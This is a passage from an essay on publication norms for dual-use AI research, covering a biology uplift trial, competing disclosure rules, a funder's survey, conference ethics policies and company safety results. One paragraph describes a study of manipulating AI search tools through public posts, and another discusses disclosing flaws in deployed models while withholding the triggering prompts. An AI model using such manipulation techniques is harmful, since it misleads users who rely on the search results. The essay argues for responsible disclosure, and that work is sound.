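Other results suggested that the models helped somewhat. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible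 range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to settle whether models made a difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference, but better evidence against a very large effect. A *U* of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that safety studies should be able to detect, is well outside the trial's confidence interval.

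The results also apply only to novices using models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. A trained biologist might ask better questions and notice when a model was wrong. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do.

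Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Growing cells takes practical skill that people may learn more easily by watching someone do it. Written instructions from a model or a paper may therefore add less to a novice's abilities than they seem to, at least in laboratory work. Cyberattacks are different because an attacker can run published code without learning any manual skill.

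### Four decisions

The strict norm, the minimal-externalities rule and the direct-harm norm lead to different decisions about the same work.

| Result or project | Strict norm | Minimal-externalities rule | Weighing direct harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training shortcut found during interpretability work | Withhold it | Choose another project | Publish the mechanism and consider leaving out the design |
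| Better measurements of AI capabilities | Don't fund them | Prefer tests that help developers least | Fund them and restrict dangerous methods |
| Test of dangerous biological knowledge | Withhold it | Publish it | Publish the design and overall results, and restrict the details |
| Flaw in a deployed model | Withhold it | Publish it | Tell the developer, then publish without the method |

The last two rows show that the minimal-externalities rule isn't always the more cautious one. It concerns general capabilities, so by itself it gives no reason to withhold an attack method that leaves a model's capabilities unchanged. Hendrycks would surely object to publishing a dangerous recipe, but he would need a different rule to justify the objection.

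The training shortcut is the hardest case for people who favour openness. The harm from a cheaper design is indirect, so under a norm that counted only direct harms, the researcher should publish everything. The same is true under Millidge's conditions, unless she has shown that the design works at scale and has no value for safety. Hobbhahn and Chan would have her show the design to a few trusted people first. Nanda's question gives her a reason to publish the mechanism without the design, since the design mainly helps people save money.

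Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, faced the second decision in 2023. Ajeya Cotra's team wanted to invite proposals for better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, because the measurements might reveal commercial uses that attracted investment, or help developers improve their training methods. But she thought the benefits were greater. If advanced AI was coming soon, good measurements would help convince people of it, and developers could tie their precautions to what a model could do.

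Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse, so she asked 47 experienced people working on AI risk for their views before going ahead with the plan. Thirty replied. Twenty-five thought it would do more good than harm or leaned that way, one leaned the other way, and four had no idea. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, a narrow majority of the 47 would still have supported it.

Many of the supporters had mixed feelings, and 11 of the 30 had at first felt torn. Soares, one of the four who had no idea, feared that the tests would give people a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to a bad result. Habryka leaned in favour, but his support depended on how the money was spent. He thought spending $5 million to train advanced models in many game environments would be bad, but that experiments costing less than $1 million were probably good.

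A critic said that someone independent should have run the survey, since Cotra had chosen the respondents and had a lot of influence over funding in their field. The survey wasn't anonymous, so people who hoped for grants may have been reluctant to oppose her. Running it was still better than deciding alone, because she asked early enough that objections could have stopped the plan.

The strict norm forbids the plan because Cotra expected it to speed up AI. The direct-harm norm permits it because the harm depended on what investors and developers did with the measurements. Cotra weighed the indirect harm anyway, and as a funder she was better placed to do so than someone writing a single paper. The minimal-externalities rule would favour tests of dangerous abilities over tests of general usefulness. One respondent also felt more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, because they were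 less closely tied to improving capabilities overall.

Tests of dangerous abilities carry their own direct risk. *BioDisclose* (2026), for example, tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information when users try to extract it. The team's policy is to publish the risk categories, scoring rules, analysis code and overall results, along with descriptions of the 24 scenarios that use placeholders for restricted substances, quantities and procedures. Other researchers can then see how the test works and check the statistics without learning anything that would help them do harm. They can't fully repeat the test from the public material, so they depend on the team to give suitable people access to the rest.

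Someone who finds a flaw in a deployed model should normally tell its developer first. Once the developer has had a reasonable time to respond, the researcher can report what the model did, how often it happened and how serious it was, but leave out the prompts that caused it. This gives users and regulators a reason to act. Attackers also learn that a flaw exists, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. If the description makes the method obvious, the researcher might delay even this report. Delay is less useful when people have already downloaded the model, since the developer can't repair their copies.

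*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) similarly reports measurements of how vulnerable AI search tools are to manipulation through public posts, but withholds the templates for generating posts and other tools that would make manipulation easier. Its stated reasons for publishing the measurements are that attackers would learn little, because companies already sell such manipulation as a service, and that people trying to prevent it need to know how serious the problem is. This argument about uplift justifies publishing the measurements better than it would justify publishing the templates, which would be new to people who can't afford the service.

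### Harms that are indirect or gradual

The main objection is that the norm may leave out the largest harms. The disputed harm from RLHF came through investment and competition, and nobody could have found it by asking how a criminal might use the original papers.

The training shortcut shows how much indirect harm might matter. A design that needs a fifth less computation gives developers 1.25 times as much training for the same money. If a year of progress improves capabilities as much as doubling training computation, the design is equivalent to about four months of progress. If there is a 2% chance that the design works in the largest models and that nobody else would have found it in time, publishing it brings dangerous AI forward by just over two days on average. With Christiano's value of 10 for *C*, the design would have to advance safety research by more than three weeks to make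 up for this, which it probably wouldn't do.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the norm should count an indirect harm when the researcher has some basis for estimating it. It should leave out only the remote effects she can't estimate, such as whether her paper will make the field more exciting to investors. Some of those effects may be large, so leaving them out is a real drawback. But the strict norm accounts for them only by forbidding nearly everything, and a researcher who tries to calculate them will mostly be making up numbers.

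Another objection is that many results may be harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of managing each one. His chance of completing the attack is about 0.1%. A paper that makes one step certain raises this to about 0.2%, which seems negligible. If nine more papers each make one of the remaining steps certain, his chance doubles each time until he always succeeds. The first paper added about 0.1 percentage points and the last added 50, although each solved only one step.

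If every team compares its own paper with what is already public, the early teams will publish, and nobody can withdraw their papers when the later ones appear. Each publication makes it easier for the next team to say that most of the information is already available. For very severe harms, a team should therefore also ask what its result would add if other people solved the remaining steps. A single team may not know what others are about to publish, so somebody with a wider view has to watch for dangerous combinations. A funder of several related projects or a conference that receives many papers on the same subject could do this.

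### Who checks the decision

Hendrycks's warning about bias applies to this norm too, because the person who estimates the harm is usually the one who wants to publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of these, 31 acknowledged that the work was dual-use, but only seven of those reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. Papers that released their code or prompts were more likely to mention dual use than papers that withheld them (70% versus 44%).

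Given these figures, a paragraph about dual use is weak evidence that the researchers changed anything because of it. The figures don't show that the releases did any harm, and some researchers may have been right to release everything because attackers already had similar tools.

Conferences have started to ask for more, and their rules are closer to the direct-harm norm than to the strict one. In its checklist, NeurIPS (2022) told authors who saw a "direct path to any negative applications" to point it out, even in basic research. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, takes a similar approach in its current *Research Ethics* rules. It tells authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work and to explain their decisions, but doesn't expect them to deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Researchers would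 therefore have little to write for a paper on how networks store facts, but would have to explain why publishing a new attack was justified.

The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) covers a wider range of harms. The conference asks researchers to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people, through direct use, side effects or misuse. Models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards, and anyone who exposes a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The conference can reject papers that violate its code. In the same code, it asks for enough information to reproduce the results, which is hard to provide when the method is the dangerous part. A description such as the one in *BioDisclose* may satisfy both demands, but reviewers have to decide how much an author can leave out.

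Computer security conferences go further by requiring every author to explain the decision. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that all papers submitted to the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium had to include an analysis of how the work might affect different groups of people. USENIX's guidelines for the previous year encouraged researchers to consider everyone with a stake in the work, not only the most obvious people. According to a University of Edinburgh lecture on this kind of analysis, researchers have to justify doing the work and, separately, publishing it. They can weigh harms against benefits, check that they haven't violated anyone's rights, or do both.

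Conference review has two weaknesses as a safeguard. It often comes too late, because many machine-learning researchers post their papers online before or during review. A conference can then reject a dangerous paper but can't remove it from the internet. Outsiders also learn little from the decisions. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says it won't publicly label papers that reviewers have flagged, and researchers whose papers are accepted decide whether to release their ethics reviews. This avoids drawing attention to dangerous work but makes it hard for other researchers to learn where the limits are.

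Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, an outside advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Those companies could have an interest in a result that made language models look less dangerous. A board without funders would have been easier to trust, though nothing suggests that their presence affected the decision, and the published paper reports the findings that point towards uplift.

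Navaie proposes that a committee with at least one independent safety reviewer, and usually an outside expert, review each decision to withhold material. The committee would have to name the threat, estimate how likely and serious the harm is, consider whether milder measures would work, choose a level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision again. If any of these were missing, the committee would have reason to refuse the restriction. Its members would sign a public record of the kind of material withheld, and others could appeal to a new committee.

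This is a good way to prevent the unchecked secrecy that Millidge described, because people can challenge a restriction without seeing the dangerous material. It is still a proposal, and it would take a lot of time if researchers used it for every doubtful paper. It would also miss dangerous results that researchers wrongly think are safe, because they would never ask the committee to restrict them. Somebody therefore also has to check a sample of papers before publication, or at least those on subjects where direct harm is common.

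Publishing research openly doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the science. In a small pilot study, Navaie looked for independent verification of the central claims of ten alignment papers and found none. Only one person assessed the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every published paper gets the criticism that makes publishing worthwhile.

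### Safety results that companies keep private

AI companies make these decisions about their own products and may have commercial reasons to withhold results. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, most by AI companies, of whether language models help people with harmful tasks. Only one released its data, and four didn't state how many people took part. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that companies routinely withhold the material people need to check claims that a model is safe, and that the most important claims are therefore often the hardest to reproduce.

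Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since the full record of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. Under the direct-harm norm, the company would say which material is dangerous and release the rest. The number of participants and the success rate in each group would rarely help anyone build a weapon, but without them outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring result comes from a good study or a very small one.

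Outside evaluators who work with a company face the same choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several options for what they could tell the public. They could say nothing, disclose only that an assessment took place, or publish a summary of their main findings, access, limitations and recommendations without presenting all the evidence. In each case, the developer would see the full findings before publication, as developers did in trial assessments by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The company could then publish a response saying which recommendations it would follow and when.

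Showing a developer the findings before publication gives it time to correct a flaw, but also a chance to press for changes. To limit this pressure, researchers and the developer could agree before the assessment that the developer may ask them to remove details that would help an attacker, but not findings that embarrass it.

Different readers may also need different amounts of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants supported sharing general findings about risks widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. For example, a government body might receive the prompts that made a model misbehave, while the public would learn how often the model misbehaved and whether the company had fixed the problem. Participants also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose problems, because a company that expects to be punished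 for reporting a risk has a strong reason to hide it.
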